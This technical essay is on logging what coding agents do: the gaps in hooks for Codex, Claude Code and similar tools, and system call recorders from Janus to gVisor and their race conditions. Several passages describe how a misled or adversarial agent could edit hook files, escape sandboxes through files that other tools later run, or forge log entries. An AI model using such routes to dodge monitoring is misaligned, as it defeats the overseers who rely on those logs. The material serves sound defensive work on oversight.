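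As of May 2026, Codex's hooks caught only simple shell calls and missed web searches. OpenAI described the hook that runs before a tool as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool.

A hook that filters by tool name can miss commands. In Vibe Code, commands that the agent starts in the background go through a separate tool, so a hook that matches only the ordinary shell tool doesn't fire for them. Claude Code has a similar separate tool, and a hook that fires after ordinary shell commands doesn't fire for it. A logging hook is therefore safer without a filter, though it records more entries.

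An administrator can look outside the log for signs that records are missing. Elastic treats it as a warning sign when a machine's events stop but the machine stays active, and suggests comparing the log with an osquery inventory of machines that have the agent installed. Prempti has a health check that sends a synthetic event and confirms that the system responds. This check would catch a broken script, but it can't reveal that the agent never fires a hook for a particular tool.

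### Who can change the hooks

Elastic acknowledges that a developer with administrator rights can remove its hooks or edit the script. On macOS, the developer can also change the log file before the monitoring program copies it. The agent may be able to change the file too, so if the agent is misled or adversarial, the log is reliable only once the copy has left the machine.

Hook settings raise the same problem. Cursor, Claude Code, Codex, Copilot and Vibe Code all accept hooks from a file in the project or in the user's home directory, where an agent can often write. In Vibe Code, if the user has marked the project folder as trusted, a project's hook replaces one of the same name in the home directory, so a logging hook defined only in the home directory may not run in every project.

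Most of these products give administrators a stronger option. In Claude Code, users can't disable hooks that come from their organisation's managed settings. On macOS and Linux, Copilot's command-line program requires that policy files belong to the root account and that other users can't write to them. Codex also has managed hooks. It asks the user to approve the exact definition of any other hook, and if the definition changes, it skips the hook until the user approves it again. This keeps a hook altered by a stranger from running, but a legitimate update to a logging hook can also stop the recording until someone approves it.

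An organisation's control may not extend to every account or environment. Elastic sends hooks to its Linux machines through its company Cursor account, so a developer who logs in with a personal account doesn't receive them. Copilot's cloud agent doesn't support the protected policy files. When a job ends, the agent also discards any file a hook wrote, so the hook has to send its log elsewhere over a network connection that a firewall restricts by default.

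Prempti runs under the user's own account and keeps its custom rules in the user's home directory. Its default rules look for tool calls that tamper with hooks or with the agent's sandbox. Grasso still warns that a determined agent may find a path that the hook doesn't cover.

### Wrappers closer to the helper

A search-path wrapper receives a command's arguments after the shell has filled in variables and expanded wildcards, whereas a hook receives the command text beforehand. A wrapper can also catch commands that other programs start. If the test runner looks up the helper by name and a wrapper of that name comes first on the path, the wrapper records the helper's start.

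This works only for commands that someone thought to wrap. A program that starts the helper by its full path bypasses the wrapper because it doesn't use the search path, and some commands are built into the shell and have no separate file to replace. Even when the wrapper does run, it has access to the helper's arguments but not to the file read or the connection.

A library wrapper can see both. Kuperman and Spafford (1998), in *Generation of Application Level Audit Data via Library Interposition*, built one for Linux at Purdue University. When a program starts, the dynamic linker connects its function calls to shared libraries. They set the linker to search their library first, so their version of a function could record the arguments, call the original and return its result without any change to the program or the system's libraries.

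They described the approach as a possible "flight recorder" for programs. The first entry for each process included the user, the program, its arguments, the process ID and the time. The library also logged risky operations that a system call tracer misses, such as copying text into memory without checking its length.

The first tests of the library exposed two previously unreported race conditions, which are faults that depend on the timing of concurrent activities. One was in the text editor Vim and the other in the copy command `cp`. Both programs opened a file by name, wrote to it, and later changed its permissions by name. Before the permissions changed, another user could have substituted a different file.

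Kuperman and Spafford wrote that the library was meant to generate audit data, not to guarantee security, and that a programmer could deliberately avoid it. One way is to use static linking, which copies the library functions into the program so that it doesn't need the linker to find them when it runs. They also noticed that a monitored program's own calls to the logging functions could redirect the recorder's messages.

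Jain and Sekar concluded more firmly, in *User-Level Infrastructure for System Call Interposition* (2000), that library wrappers are unsuitable for detecting intrusions or confining programs. They granted that wrappers are easy to build and very efficient. But programs don't have to go through the library, and a malicious one would likely bypass it by making system calls directly.

A program may also bypass a library wrapper when nobody is trying to hide anything. Programs written in Go, for example, usually make system calls on Linux without using the standard C library. If the helper did this, a library wrapper would miss its file read and its connection. Jain and Sekar instead used a separate process to intercept the system calls themselves.

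## System call interposition: the Janus sandbox

A Go program can bypass the standard C library, but it still has to make system calls, so a recorder at the system call boundary can observe the 40-millisecond helper's requests regardless of the helper's language.

Janus was one of the first tools to interpose on system calls. Goldberg, Wagner and colleagues built it at Berkeley to confine the programs that web browsers start to display downloaded files, and described it in *A Secure Environment for Untrusted Helper Applications* (1996). MIT's lecture notes give the example of a PostScript viewer. A PostScript document could contain instructions to read other files or start processes, so anyone who opened a stranger's document might run the stranger's commands with their own permissions. A developer faces much the same risk when a coding agent reads a stranger's README.

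Janus was rewritten several times, and *Traps and Pitfalls* (Garfinkel, 2003) describes the mistakes its developers made. Janus was a sandbox, built to refuse forbidden system calls. It had to work out what a call would do before it could refuse it, and a recorder has to do the same.

### One request to open a file

In the version that Garfinkel describes, a kernel module called mod_janus intercepts system calls, and an ordinary program, the monitor, decides whether to allow them. The monitor reads a policy file that lists the files and network resources a sandboxed program may use. Keeping the decisions outside the kernel made Janus easier to develop and limited the harm that a bug could do.

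To run a program, the monitor creates a child process, which closes everything it inherited. The monitor then attaches to the child through the module before the child loads the program. The program therefore starts with no files or connections open and has to request each one it needs.

Suppose that the test suite's helper runs under Janus and asks to open `config.json`.

1. The helper makes the system call, and the processor switches from the helper's code to the kernel's. Programmers call this switch a trap.
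2. A hook where system calls enter the kernel passes control to the module, because opening a file is on the list of sensitive calls.
3. The module copies the file name into kernel memory, works out its full path, puts the helper to sleep and notifies the monitor.
4. The monitor wakes up, asks the module for the details, checks them against the policy and returns its decision.
5. If the monitor allows the call, the kernel wakes the helper and carries out the call as usual. If not, the helper receives an error and the kernel never opens the file.

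Janus checks how a program obtains a file but not how it uses the file. *Ostia* (Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum, 2004) explains that Janus does not intercept reads and writes on an open file, which matters for speed. A log made at step 4 would therefore have one entry for `config.json` however much the helper read. Janus intercepts almost every call as it enters the kernel and not as it returns, so the log also would not show if the open had failed, for example because the file did not exist.

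When a sandboxed program starts a child process, the module prevents the child from running until the monitor has attached to it. The module also kills a sandboxed process if the monitor's connection to it closes. Both features fixed problems the developers encountered in an earlier version.

### Why the developers abandoned ptrace

On Linux, the first version of Janus used ptrace, a standard system call that lets one process observe and control another. The manual page *ptrace(2)* lists its main uses as debugging and tracing system calls. Wagner, one of the original developers, who wrote his master's thesis on Janus, said in a 2007 post to the Linux kernel mailing list that "ptrace sucks for this purpose."

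Two of Wagner's complaints about ptrace matter for a log. First, ptrace had no secure way to follow a program into its child processes. As Wagner explained in another post in 2009, a tracer could wait for the call that created the child to return and then attach to the child, but the child might start running first. A helper process that ran for only 40 milliseconds could do much of its work before the recording began. Second, if the tracer died, for example because the machine ran out of memory, the log would stop while the traced program kept running.

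ptrace was also slow, because the computer had to switch to the tracer and back at every read and write. It reported events through signals, the notifications that processes also use among themselves, so tracing could change how a parent and child worked together. And at the time, it had no way to refuse a single call without killing the whole program.

Linux has since fixed some of this. According to the *Manual of PTRACE(2) (v3.37)*, a tracer can have the kernel trace new child processes automatically, an option that dates from Linux 2.5.46. The Linux Programmer's Manual's *PTRACE(2)* documents another option, available since Linux 3.8, that has the kernel kill the traced programs if the tracer exits. Wagner said in both posts that he had not checked which of his complaints still applied.

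Replacing ptrace with a kernel module had its own drawbacks. An administrator has to install the module, and a bug in it could expose the whole machine, whereas a bug in the monitor would generally only defeat the sandbox. The Janus module had 1,400 lines of C and took many weeks to write. Garfinkel and colleagues note that ptrace had fewer than 300 lines and experienced maintainers, yet people still found significant vulnerabilities in it.

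### Four ways to misread a system call

A system call contains too little information to show what it will do, and a new module did not solve this harder problem. A request to use "descriptor 5" is meaningless without the process's descriptor table, which links each number to an open file or connection. A monitor has to get the missing information elsewhere, and most of the mistakes that Garfinkel reports arose at that step.

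One source of error is the monitor's own record of earlier calls. Janus's policy could treat TCP and UDP connections differently, so Janus recorded the protocol for each connection's descriptor number when the program created the connection, and looked it up later. But Unix has several ways to make an existing descriptor number refer to something else, and the developers had overlooked one. When a program used it, Janus's record still described the old connection.

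A recorder with the same fault would write entries that look correct but name the wrong connection or file. If it still listed descriptor 5 as `config.json` after the helper had reassigned the number to a credentials file, it would log the theft as a harmless read. Experienced Unix programmers made this mistake in Janus, and several others read the code without noticing it. It was discovered only during a rewrite several years later. The kernel had always held the correct information, so the fix was to query the kernel. Garfinkel advises against keeping a copy of the system's state and recommends basing each decision on as little state as possible.

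The monitor can also interpret a file name differently from the kernel. The file that `../foo` refers to depends on the current directory, and even a full path can refer to different files for different processes, because Unix can give a process its own root directory. Some names under Linux's `/proc` directory refer to whichever process uses them, so if the monitor looks up such a name, it gets information about itself instead of the program it is watching.

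Janus first resolved full paths in the monitor and got some wrong. The developers then had the module call the kernel's own path-resolution code on behalf of the sandboxed process, which also removed several hundred lines from the monitor. The principle is to reuse the kernel's code, because a copy will miss unusual cases and can become outdated when the kernel changes. For a log, this means recording the file the kernel identified as well as the name the program supplied.

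Coding agents have brought this problem back. *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) describes six coding assistants that wrote to a symbolic link in the project, which redirected the writes to a file in the user's home directory. The approval dialogs showed the link's name, so a log that copied that name would have recorded a change inside the project when the changed file was outside it.

Commey's remedy is a broker, a separate program that handles all of the agent's requests. It identifies the actual file before deciding whether to allow a request, checks that it has the same file when it opens it, and writes a signed record before the action takes effect. Of 74 test attacks, 66 succeeded against a list of approved tools, 56 against such a list combined with a typical command sandbox, and two against the broker. The broker also completed 43 of 46 legitimate operations, but only four of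 seven longer workflows. While building it, Commey found eight implementation flaws, seven of which were further cases of confusing a name with an object.

The third class of mistake is to watch the obvious route to a resource and forget the others. A program normally creates a file by opening it, but if it crashes, the kernel may write the contents of its memory to disk without any such call. One process can pass an open file to another. A program can also ask a background service to look something up, and the service then reads the file itself. Even a complete record of the program's calls would not contain that read. It appears under the service, which is not a descendant of the agent, so tracing process lineage will not connect the read to the agent.

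The delay between cause and effect can be much longer with coding agents. Commey cites a series of seven sandbox escapes. In most of them, the agent left the sandbox intact and wrote a file in the project that a tool outside the sandbox, such as the developer's editor, later ran. A system call log would show an ordinary file write by the agent and, perhaps hours later, a program started by the editor. Garfinkel's principle is to list every way in which a process can affect a resource, alone or with the help of others. For an agent, that list has to include programs that read its files after it has finished.

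The last class comes from covering only part of a complicated interface. Sandboxes commonly allow some calls and refuse others, and Garfinkel describes three successive attempts to make symbolic links safe this way. The first rule did not cover links that already existed. The second did not cover the renaming of whole directories, and the third checked only the last part of a path. Each had looked complete because the developers had considered the calls one at a time.

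A log that covers only selected calls has a similar weakness. If it records which files a program opened but not which ones it renamed, an investigator who searches for a recorded name may find the wrong file. The selection can also go out of date. Rossi, Abbadini and colleagues (2026), in *SysComb*, point out that a filter that lists forbidden calls does not block calls added in later kernels. A log limited to listed calls will also miss new ones. Garfinkel advises designers to write down the assumptions their tool depends on, because a new version of the operating system may break them.

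Garfinkel also describes races, in which a value changes between Janus's check and the kernel's use of it, and the side effects of refusing calls. For example, some programs start with full privileges, try to give them up, and never check whether the attempt worked, so a sandbox that refuses that call can make the program more dangerous. A recorder avoids these side effects because it doesn't refuse calls.

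### Why recording can be harder than refusing

Garfinkel argues that a tool that only records system calls has, in some ways, a harder job than a sandbox. The faults that let a program escape from a sandbox can also make a recorder's log inaccurate, and only the sandbox can refuse calls that would make later ones difficult to interpret.

Janus applies this defence broadly by refusing to run programs with more than one thread. Threads run at the same time within a program and share its memory. They can also share its current directory and descriptors, so one thread can change what a name or number in another thread's call refers to while that call is waiting for approval. In 2003 the restriction was tolerable because relatively few Linux programs used threads. Today many of the compilers, test runners and servers that a coding agent starts are multithreaded. Excluding them would miss much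 of the agent's work, so a recorder has to accept calls whose meaning may change while it reads them.

Garfinkel's second point is about call volume. If calls arrive faster than Janus can check them, the programs wait. This happened when the developers used a single monitor for every sandboxed process and it became a bottleneck, but the delay didn't cause it to miss any calls. A passive recorder doesn't make programs wait, so it loses events when its queue fills up, as osquery can when it falls behind the kernel's Audit system. A recorder could be made to delay programs too, but Garfinkel suspected that users would accept less delay from a tool that detects intruders than from one that stops them.

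A later reader of the log can resolve some ambiguous calls, but only if the entry includes facts that will no longer be available, such as the current directory at the time of the call or the kernel's identifier for the file. If the recorder couldn't obtain them, it should at least mark the entry as uncertain.

Another solution is for the monitor to perform the operation itself. In Ostia, Garfinkel and colleagues' successor to Janus, a sandboxed program can't open files directly. It sends a request to a trusted process, which opens the file and hands it over. If that process also kept the log, the same program would record the name and open the file, so the log would be much less likely to differ from what was opened. The kernel part of the design was only 200 lines of C and took a few days to write.

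Commey's broker applies the same idea to coding agents. *Sandlock* (2026), another sandbox for agents, is closer to Janus. The kernel enforces its fixed rules, and a small supervisor outside the kernel handles only the decisions that depend on circumstances. Sandlock adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup.

### Faster interposition and the calls it misses

Janus interrupts a program at every sensitive system call, which slows the program down. Recent research has tried to remove most of that delay without missing any calls. *System Call Interposition Without Compromise* (Jacobs, Gülmez and colleagues, 2024) compares the available methods on whether they can examine everything about a call, whether they catch every call, and whether they are fast.

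No existing method caught every call, could examine it fully, and was fast. ptrace does the first two but is very slow. seccomp filters, which run inside the kernel, are fast but can't follow a pointer into the program's memory, where file names are stored. Syscall User Dispatch, a more recent Linux facility, sends each call back to a handler inside the program. This avoids switching to another process but is still slow for programs that make many calls.

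The fastest method is to rewrite the program. On the x86-64 processors in most PCs and servers, a program makes a system call with a two-byte instruction. A tool called zpoline scans the program as it loads and replaces each of these instructions with a two-byte jump to the recorder's code in the same process. But zpoline can replace only the instructions it finds, so it can miss system calls in code that some programs generate while they run.

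Jacobs and colleagues combined the two approaches in lazypoline. The first time a program executes a system call instruction, Syscall User Dispatch catches it, and lazypoline rewrites the instruction. Every later execution goes straight to the recorder's code. Syscall User Dispatch stays on to catch instructions the program has not executed before.

The test used a small C program, run with a compiler that generates code in memory and executes it immediately. The program made one extra system call to get its own process ID. lazypoline and Syscall User Dispatch alone recorded exactly the same calls in the same order. zpoline missed the extra call because the instruction that made it did not yet exist when zpoline scanned the compiler.

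A year later, Gómez Moreno, Moutafis and colleagues showed in *Clair Obscur* (2025) that lazypoline also missed some calls. They examined both tools' designs and code, wrote test programs for the faults they found, and built a tool, K23, to avoid them. The table shows the faults that lead to missing entries.

| Source of missed calls | zpoline | lazypoline | K23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new program starts without the recorder's library | Misses them | Misses them | Catches them |
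| A program turns off Syscall User Dispatch | Not affected | Misses them | Stops the program |
| The initial scan overlooks an instruction, or the program creates it later | Misses them | Catches them | Catches them |
| Calls happen before the library loads, or Linux answers them without entering the kernel | Misses them | Misses them | Catches them |

The first of these can happen by accident, because both older tools use an environment variable to load their library, and a program can start another one with an empty environment. Gómez Moreno and colleagues first noticed the problem when their own utility for checking that interposition was working turned it off. An agent's build script could accidentally do the same, and the log would then omit everything the new program did.

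A program can also make many calls before the library loads. Even `ls`, which lists the files in a directory, made over 100. Most of these calls only prepare the program to run, but attackers have often targeted this stage of loading. Rossi and colleagues ran into the same issue when they compared their own tracer with strace, a standard tool for listing system calls. Their tracer listed fewer calls because strace started recording earlier. The shorter list suited them because they were building a filter for the program's normal work, but an investigator would want the earlier calls too.

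Rewriting can also damage the program. zpoline may misidentify data as a system call instruction and overwrite it. lazypoline changes instructions while the program is running, so another thread may execute one that is only half replaced. Such damage is worse than a missing log entry, because the log could accurately record behaviour that the recorder caused.

K23 avoids these faults by first running the program on typical inputs and noting which instructions make system calls. It found only seven in the simplest utility and 92 in the database Redis. In normal use, K23 begins with ptrace, which catches calls from the program's first instruction onward. Once the fast library has loaded, ptrace detaches and K23 rewrites only the instructions it noted. Syscall User Dispatch catches calls from the rest. When the program launches another program, K23 attaches ptrace again and repeats the process.

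Both teams measured the worst case by making a nonexistent system call 100 million times, so that almost all of the added time came from interposition. Gómez Moreno and colleagues also ran two web servers and two databases. The ranges in the table cover different configurations of the same tool.

| Method | Time per call, Jacobs and colleagues | Time per call, Gómez Moreno and colleagues | Average speed on servers and databases |
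|---|---|---|---|
| No interposition | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| zpoline | 1.23 | 1.13–1.16 | 98.3–98.9% |
| lazypoline | 1.66–2.38 | 1.38 | 98.3% |
| K23 | Not tested | 1.28–1.39 | 97.9–98.6% |
| Syscall User Dispatch alone | 20.8 | 15.3 | 56.7% |

The two teams used different processors and kernels, so their figures for lazypoline are not directly comparable. The higher figure, from Jacobs and colleagues, includes the overhead of saving some additional processor registers. Saving them matters because, on one of the two Linux systems they examined, all ten common utilities relied on at least one of these registers keeping its value during a system call.

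On servers, K23 catches the calls that the earlier tools miss, with about 2 percent overhead. The overhead for a coding agent could be very different. K23's developers consider the time spent in its slow ptrace stage negligible except for extremely short programs. A test suite that starts hundreds of 40-millisecond helpers would go through that stage hundreds of times, and none of the benchmarks resembles that workload.

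All three fast tools also keep the recorder in the same memory as the program it records. Jacobs and colleagues state that lazypoline gives no guarantee against an attacker who targets the recorder. Gómez Moreno and colleagues assume a separate mechanism protects K23's memory. Rossi and colleagues consider lazypoline unsuitable for security because Syscall User Dispatch lets through calls from parts of memory that are exempt from interception. Jacobs and colleagues had anticipated this and exempted no memory, but the byte that turns interception on and off still needs protection.

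These tools are therefore well suited to recording an honest agent's programs. With an adversarial agent, the recorder needs to be somewhere the agent's programs can't write, either in a separate process or in the kernel. According to MIT's notes, Linux, Windows and macOS have all since added sandboxing to the kernel, partly to avoid the kinds of mistakes Garfinkel described.

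## When the log and the kernel read different values: GSWTK, Systrace and CerbNG

The agent's programs cannot reach a recorder inside the kernel, but the recorder can still write false entries. This is because some of the values it logs are stored in the monitored program's memory, and the program can change them while the recorder is working.

### Two readings of one address

A program passes short values, such as a process ID or a descriptor number, directly to the kernel. The kernel copies them when the call arrives, and a recorder at that point uses the same copy. The program keeps file names, network addresses, the command line of a new program and any data it writes to a file in its own memory, and passes only a pointer to their location. *Exploiting Concurrency Vulnerabilities in System Call Wrappers* (Watson, 2007) calls these indirect arguments.

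The kernel follows a pointer only when it needs the value, usually after the recorder has run, so the recorder has to follow the pointer itself and copy the value. Suppose the helper requests a connection to the test database. The recorder reads the address from the helper's memory and logs it. The kernel then reads the same memory and connects to the address it finds there. If another thread in the helper has changed the address between the two reads, the log shows the test database, but the connection goes to a stranger's server. Nothing in the log entry suggests an error, because its time, process and address are all plausible.

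A time-of-check-to-time-of-use fault occurs when a value changes after a system checks it but before the system acts on it. In a sandbox, this can let a forbidden operation through. Watson introduced the term time-of-audit-to-time-of-use for the equivalent fault in a recorder, where the log differs from what the kernel did.

A recorder that runs after the call has finished can log whether the call succeeded, but if it reads the address then, the program may already have replaced it.

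### Watson's findings

Watson examined three systems that wrapped system calls. The Generic Software Wrappers Toolkit (GSWTK) let people write a separate wrapper for each task, such as logging connections or detecting intrusions. Systrace, which came with OpenBSD and NetBSD, left its decisions to an ordinary process, much as Janus did. CerbNG applied a set of rules to system calls on FreeBSD. All three had faults that let a program get around access rules and falsify logs.

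GSWTK came with 23 wrappers that ran on Unix. Watson tested some of them and inspected the rest, and found that 16 had at least one fault. The table shows some of the wrappers that monitored programs.

| GSWTK wrapper | What it relied on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Counts system calls | Call number | Unaffected |
| Looks for unusual sequences of calls | Call number | Unaffected |
| Tracks network connections | Address in the program's memory | Could report the wrong address or port |
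| Prints when processes start and end | Program name in memory | Could print the wrong program |
| Audits file operations | File name in memory | Could miss operations |
| Detects unusual access by a mail server | File name in memory | Could fail to raise an alert |

A wrapper that denied all privileged operations was also unaffected, because it relied on the kernel's record of the process's credentials. An investigator would most want the connection tracker for the helper, but that wrapper could report the wrong address.

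The other two systems had the same problem with command lines. A prerelease version of sudo, a tool that runs commands with another user's rights, used Systrace to log those commands. Watson made it log the wrong command lines, which hid everything an intruder did next. A CerbNG rule that logged program starts also produced false entries.

Provos, who designed Systrace, explained in *Improving Host Security with System Call Policies* (2003) that two processes sharing memory could make Systrace check one set of arguments and the kernel use another. Systrace was supposed to prevent this by giving the kernel the copy it had already checked, in a buffer that the program could not write to. Provos concluded that evasion was no longer possible. Four years later, Watson found that Systrace put the copies in a reserved part of the process's own memory, which did not protect them from other threads.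 On OpenBSD, this approach could fail even without other threads.

By then, monkey.org, a company that rented out Unix accounts, had used Systrace logs in practice. Provos reported about 350,000 entries there for 142 users over two months, covering refused calls, program starts and network connections. The most useful details of a program start or connection are indirect arguments, the kind a program could falsify. Provos reported no false entries, but a successful forgery would have looked like any other entry.

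Although these attacks depend on a race, every type that Watson tried worked reliably on all three systems. An honest program has little reason to change an argument while the kernel is using it, so the chance of a false entry depends on whether someone wants one, unlike the chance that a poller misses a short process. *Concurrency and security*, a lecture at Cambridge (Watson, 2014), advises treating such faults as malicious and not as a matter of probability. Ordinary testing is a poor way to find them because the timing that triggers them may never occur in a test. An organisation could compare its recorder's log with thousands of known actions, find no errors, and still have a log that a hostile program can falsify.

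Even if a coding agent is not adversarial, hostile text can lead it to install a stranger's package, and the code in that package can falsify the log while the agent works on its assigned task.

### Why a wrapper only looks like a reference monitor

These wrappers seemed to meet Anderson's three requirements. They ran in the kernel, where ordinary programs could not tamper with them, and they ran on every system call. Their code was separate from the rest of the kernel and fairly easy to review. In a diagram, a wrapper sits between programs and the kernel, as a reference monitor sits between users and resources.

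Watson argued that this resemblance is misleading because a wrapper does not synchronise with the kernel it guards, and wrote "No time axis in neat picture" on a lecture slide about the comparison. The kernel carries out a system call in several steps, and the arguments can change between when the wrapper reads them and when the kernel does.

Complete mediation of system calls is therefore weaker than complete mediation of access to files and connections. The GSWTK wrapper that counted calls was accurate because every call passed through it. But the kernel determines which file a call opens only when it reads the name and looks it up, so a wrapper that runs earlier can log every call and still record the wrong file each time.

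The lack of synchronisation is also hard to fix, because a wrapper that synchronised with the kernel would have to depend on the internal details it was designed to avoid. Wrappers were attractive because developers could add them without changing the kernel or even having its source code. According to the lecture, almost all commercial antivirus products used the technique.

### Repairs and what they cost

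Watson distinguishes syntactic races, in which the wrapper and the kernel read different values, from semantic races, in which they read the same value but interpret it differently. For example, both may read the same file name, but a process may replace a directory in the path with a symbolic link to another location before the kernel opens the file. Many of the proposed repairs stop only syntactic races.

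| Repair | Stops syntactic races | Stops semantic races | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect the argument's memory during the call | Yes, if done correctly | No | Can disrupt multithreaded programs |
| Cache arguments in the kernel | Yes | No | Extra copying on every call |
| Send all arguments in one message | Yes | No | Major changes to the kernel |
| Have a trusted component perform the operation | Yes | Yes, if it opens files safely | Slower calls or missing features |
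| Move the check to where the kernel uses the object | Yes | Yes, if the kernel prevents changes during the check | Changes throughout the kernel |

CerbNG tried to protect memory by making it read-only during the call. But the kernel protects memory in whole pages, so another thread can fail when it tries to change unrelated data on the same page. Watson also found several mistakes in CerbNG's protection, so it did not reliably stop the races.

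SLIC, another interposition system, kept a copy of each argument in the kernel and made both the kernel and its extensions use that copy. This avoids the problem with pages, but it requires replacing the kernel's copying routines, and every indirect argument takes time and memory. The later version of Janus also copied arguments into the kernel. Garfinkel and colleagues said the copying made up about a quarter of the code in Janus's kernel module and did not remove the race with symbolic links. They knew of no sandbox of the same design that had solved that race.

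Sending the arguments as a single message would give the wrapper and the kernel the same values. However, the code that receives a system call would need the argument layout of every call, and existing kernels spread that information across many components.

Another proposal was to let the call finish, check for signs of a race and repair any damage. Watson pointed out that some calls have complex side effects and that the later check is also open to races. A recorder does not need to repair damage, but a second unreliable reading would not establish which address the kernel had used.

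The more thorough approach puts the check inside the kernel, at the point where the kernel uses the file or connection. The kernel can then hold a lock that prevents other activities from changing the object during the check. Linux Security Modules generally work this way, although a kernel tracer that reads arguments from the program's memory can still record different values from those the kernel uses. The protection from locks also varies. FreeBSD's framework requires locks on the objects it checks, whereas a framework in NetBSD and macOS can refer a check to an ordinary process, and the kernel can't hold some locks while it waits for the answer.

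### Delegating the operation: Ostia and gVisor

Ostia, the successor to Janus, has a trusted process open files and connections for the sandboxed program. A small library inside the program turns each attempt to open one into a message to that process. The program can't change the message after sending it, so the trusted process can check, use and log the same name.

The trusted process also has its own working directory and descriptors, which the program's threads cannot change. Ostia could therefore run multithreaded programs, which Janus did not allow. But the trusted process still shares the file system with every other program on the machine. If it opened files carelessly, someone could redirect it with a symbolic link. Garfinkel and colleagues addressed this by following the operating system's rules for opening files safely.

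Starting a program is an exception, because a process can replace only itself with a new program, not another process. Ostia's kernel module provides a special call that starts a program from a file that is already open. This fixes which file will run, but the command-line arguments still come from the calling process. A log of agent activity must record those too, since the same program can run a test or delete a directory depending on its arguments.

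Ostia added less than 1 percent to the running time of a web server, a decompression program and an audio encoder. Unpacking, configuring and compiling a small program took about 25 percent longer under Ostia and 8 percent longer under Janus. The developers found this acceptable because people rarely built untrusted software. Coding agents routinely do, so the worst case of 2004 is now closer to normal use. Ostia was much faster than Janus with many processes at once, taking 32 seconds instead of 376 when 100 processes shared the work of opening and closing a million files.

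gVisor takes delegation further. Its main component, the Sentry, acts as a kernel for the programs in a sandbox and has its own implementation of each system call it supports. As gVisor's *Security Model* explains, no call goes directly to the host's kernel. The same page contrasts this with ordinary ptrace sandboxes, which inspect a call and then let it continue. Those sandboxes can't avoid time-of-check-to-time-of-use races unless they disable multithreading.

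gVisor can also produce a log. gVisor's *Runtime Monitoring* describes events for every system call, which the Sentry sends to a separate process outside the sandbox. Guerra, Susini and Jiménez Miras (2022) connected this feed to Falco, so that the Sentry carries out each call and also reports it. An event for opening a file can include the file name, and for calls that use a descriptor, gVisor can add the full path of the file behind it.

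Even though the Sentry both acts and reports, it must fill in the log entry from the copy it used for the operation. If it read the program's memory a second time for the log, the logged value could again differ from the one it used. Anyone who relies on the file names in such a log should check the code to confirm that the Sentry reuses its copy.

The gVisor developers have to write their own version of every kernel feature that programs need. They leave out some specialised features and accept lower performance for some workloads. *Sandlock* lists compatibility and speed problems with build tools, and gives a startup time of about 200 milliseconds. Starting a new sandbox for each 40-millisecond helper would take about five times as long as running the helper, but a single gVisor sandbox can run a whole test suite.

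### The warning about seccomp user notification

Linux has since gained a feature that makes it easy to repeat the mistake. Seccomp filters can't follow pointers. The Linux kernel documentation's *Seccomp BPF (SECure COMPuting with filters)* presents this limit as an advantage because it prevents the races that affect other interposition systems, but it also means a filter can't tell `config.json` from a credentials file.

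User notification, available since Linux 5.0, gets around the limit. The filter pauses the program and passes the call to a supervisor, an ordinary process that can read the file name from the program's memory. The supervisor can perform the operation itself and return the result. Since Linux 5.5, it can also tell the kernel to continue with the original call, and the kernel then reads the file name again.

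Linux man-pages' *seccomp_unotify(2)* warns that "this mechanism must not be used to make security policy decisions", because an attacker can rewrite a call's arguments while the program waits for the supervisor to answer. Brauner, Cook and Kerrisk added this "strongly worded text" to *seccomp_unotify.2* after a report from Jann Horn. A supervisor may safely let a call continue only if the kernel or another mechanism is sure to block anything dangerous.

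That condition protects the system but doesn't keep the log accurate. Suppose the developer's account can read both `config.json` and the credentials file. The supervisor logs a request for `config.json` and lets the call continue, but the helper changes the name to the credentials file before the kernel reads it. The kernel opens the credentials file without violating any access rule, because the account has permission to read it, but the log still names `config.json`.

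Even a program that isn't malicious can cause errors. A signal may interrupt the program while the supervisor is reading its memory, and the program may then reuse that memory for something else. After reading a value, the supervisor therefore has to confirm that the call is still waiting before it uses the value. If the kernel restarts an interrupted call, the supervisor may also receive several notifications for it, and a simple log would show several attempts where the program made one. A newer option for restarting interrupted calls comes with the caution that it "does not provide an argument snapshot or prevent TOCTOU" (time-of-check-to-time-of-use).

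The feature, when used as intended, supports delegation without a custom kernel module. Since Linux 5.9, a supervisor can open a file and place it directly among the program's open files. *Sandlock* applies the same principle to network connections. It reads the destination once, checks its copy, and uses that copy to connect. It deliberately omits file names from the events it reports to other software and relies on fixed kernel rules to control file access. This prevents false file names from appearing in the events, but it also means an investigator can't use the events to identify which file the helper opened.

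### Which fields to trust

The most reliable fields in a log made at the system call boundary come from the kernel: the type of call, the process and user that made it, and whether it succeeded. These are enough to establish that the helper opened a file and then made a connection. If the recorder kept the process lineage, they can also show which process started the helper.

Direct arguments are accurate as numbers, but determining which file a descriptor number refers to also requires the kernel's identifier for that file, as the mistake in Janus showed.

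File names, network addresses, command lines and written data are the least reliable parts of a log if the recorder read them from the program's memory. They are reliable if the recorder took them from the copy that the kernel used, or if the component that writes the log also performed the operation. If the recorder has only the file name that the program supplied, it should label the field "requested file" rather than "opened file", because the kernel may have opened a different file.

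An accurate log entry for `npm test` identifies the command, but what the command does depends on the project's files, which can change after the agent reads them and before the test runs. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) also uses the term time-of-check-to-time-of-use for this kind of mistake, in which an agent checks a file or web page and then acts on outdated information. The survey found only two papers on it, one of which tested agents on 66 tasks and reduced the rate of such faults from 12 to 8 percent. The kernel's record of the agent's action could be correct in every field and still not be enough to find the mistake. An investigator would also need the version of the file that the agent read and the version that was there when the command ran.

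## Tracing inside the kernel: Linux Security Modules, Falco, Tracee and Tetragon

The most thorough repair Watson discussed was to move the check to the point where the kernel uses the file or connection. Linux has had hooks at such points since the early 2000s, in the Linux Security Modules (LSM) framework. Each hook is a call in the kernel's source code to a security module, such as SELinux, shortly before a sensitive operation. LSM's developers designed it for refusing operations, but a recorder can use the same hooks. A recorder can also attach where system calls enter and leave the kernel, or to almost any kernel function in between.

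### What each attachment point knows

*Verifying the Reliability of Operating System-Level Information Flow Control in Linux* (Georget, Jaume and colleagues, 2017) divides a typical system call into six stages. The kernel makes basic checks, makes further checks and takes any locks it needs, calls the LSM hook, performs the operation, releases the locks, and returns. The stage at which a recorder attaches determines what it can log about the 40-millisecond helper.

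At entry, the recorder has the call type and the arguments the helper supplied, and at exit it has the outcome. At both points it has to read file names and addresses from the helper's memory, which risks a race.

Between a system call's entry and exit, a recorder can use a tracepoint, a place kernel developers have marked for tracing, or a kernel probe, which attaches to a chosen kernel function. A probe can read the function's arguments, which often include the kernel's own data about a process or file. Kernel developers can rename or rewrite internal functions in any release, so probes tend to need more maintenance than tracepoints.

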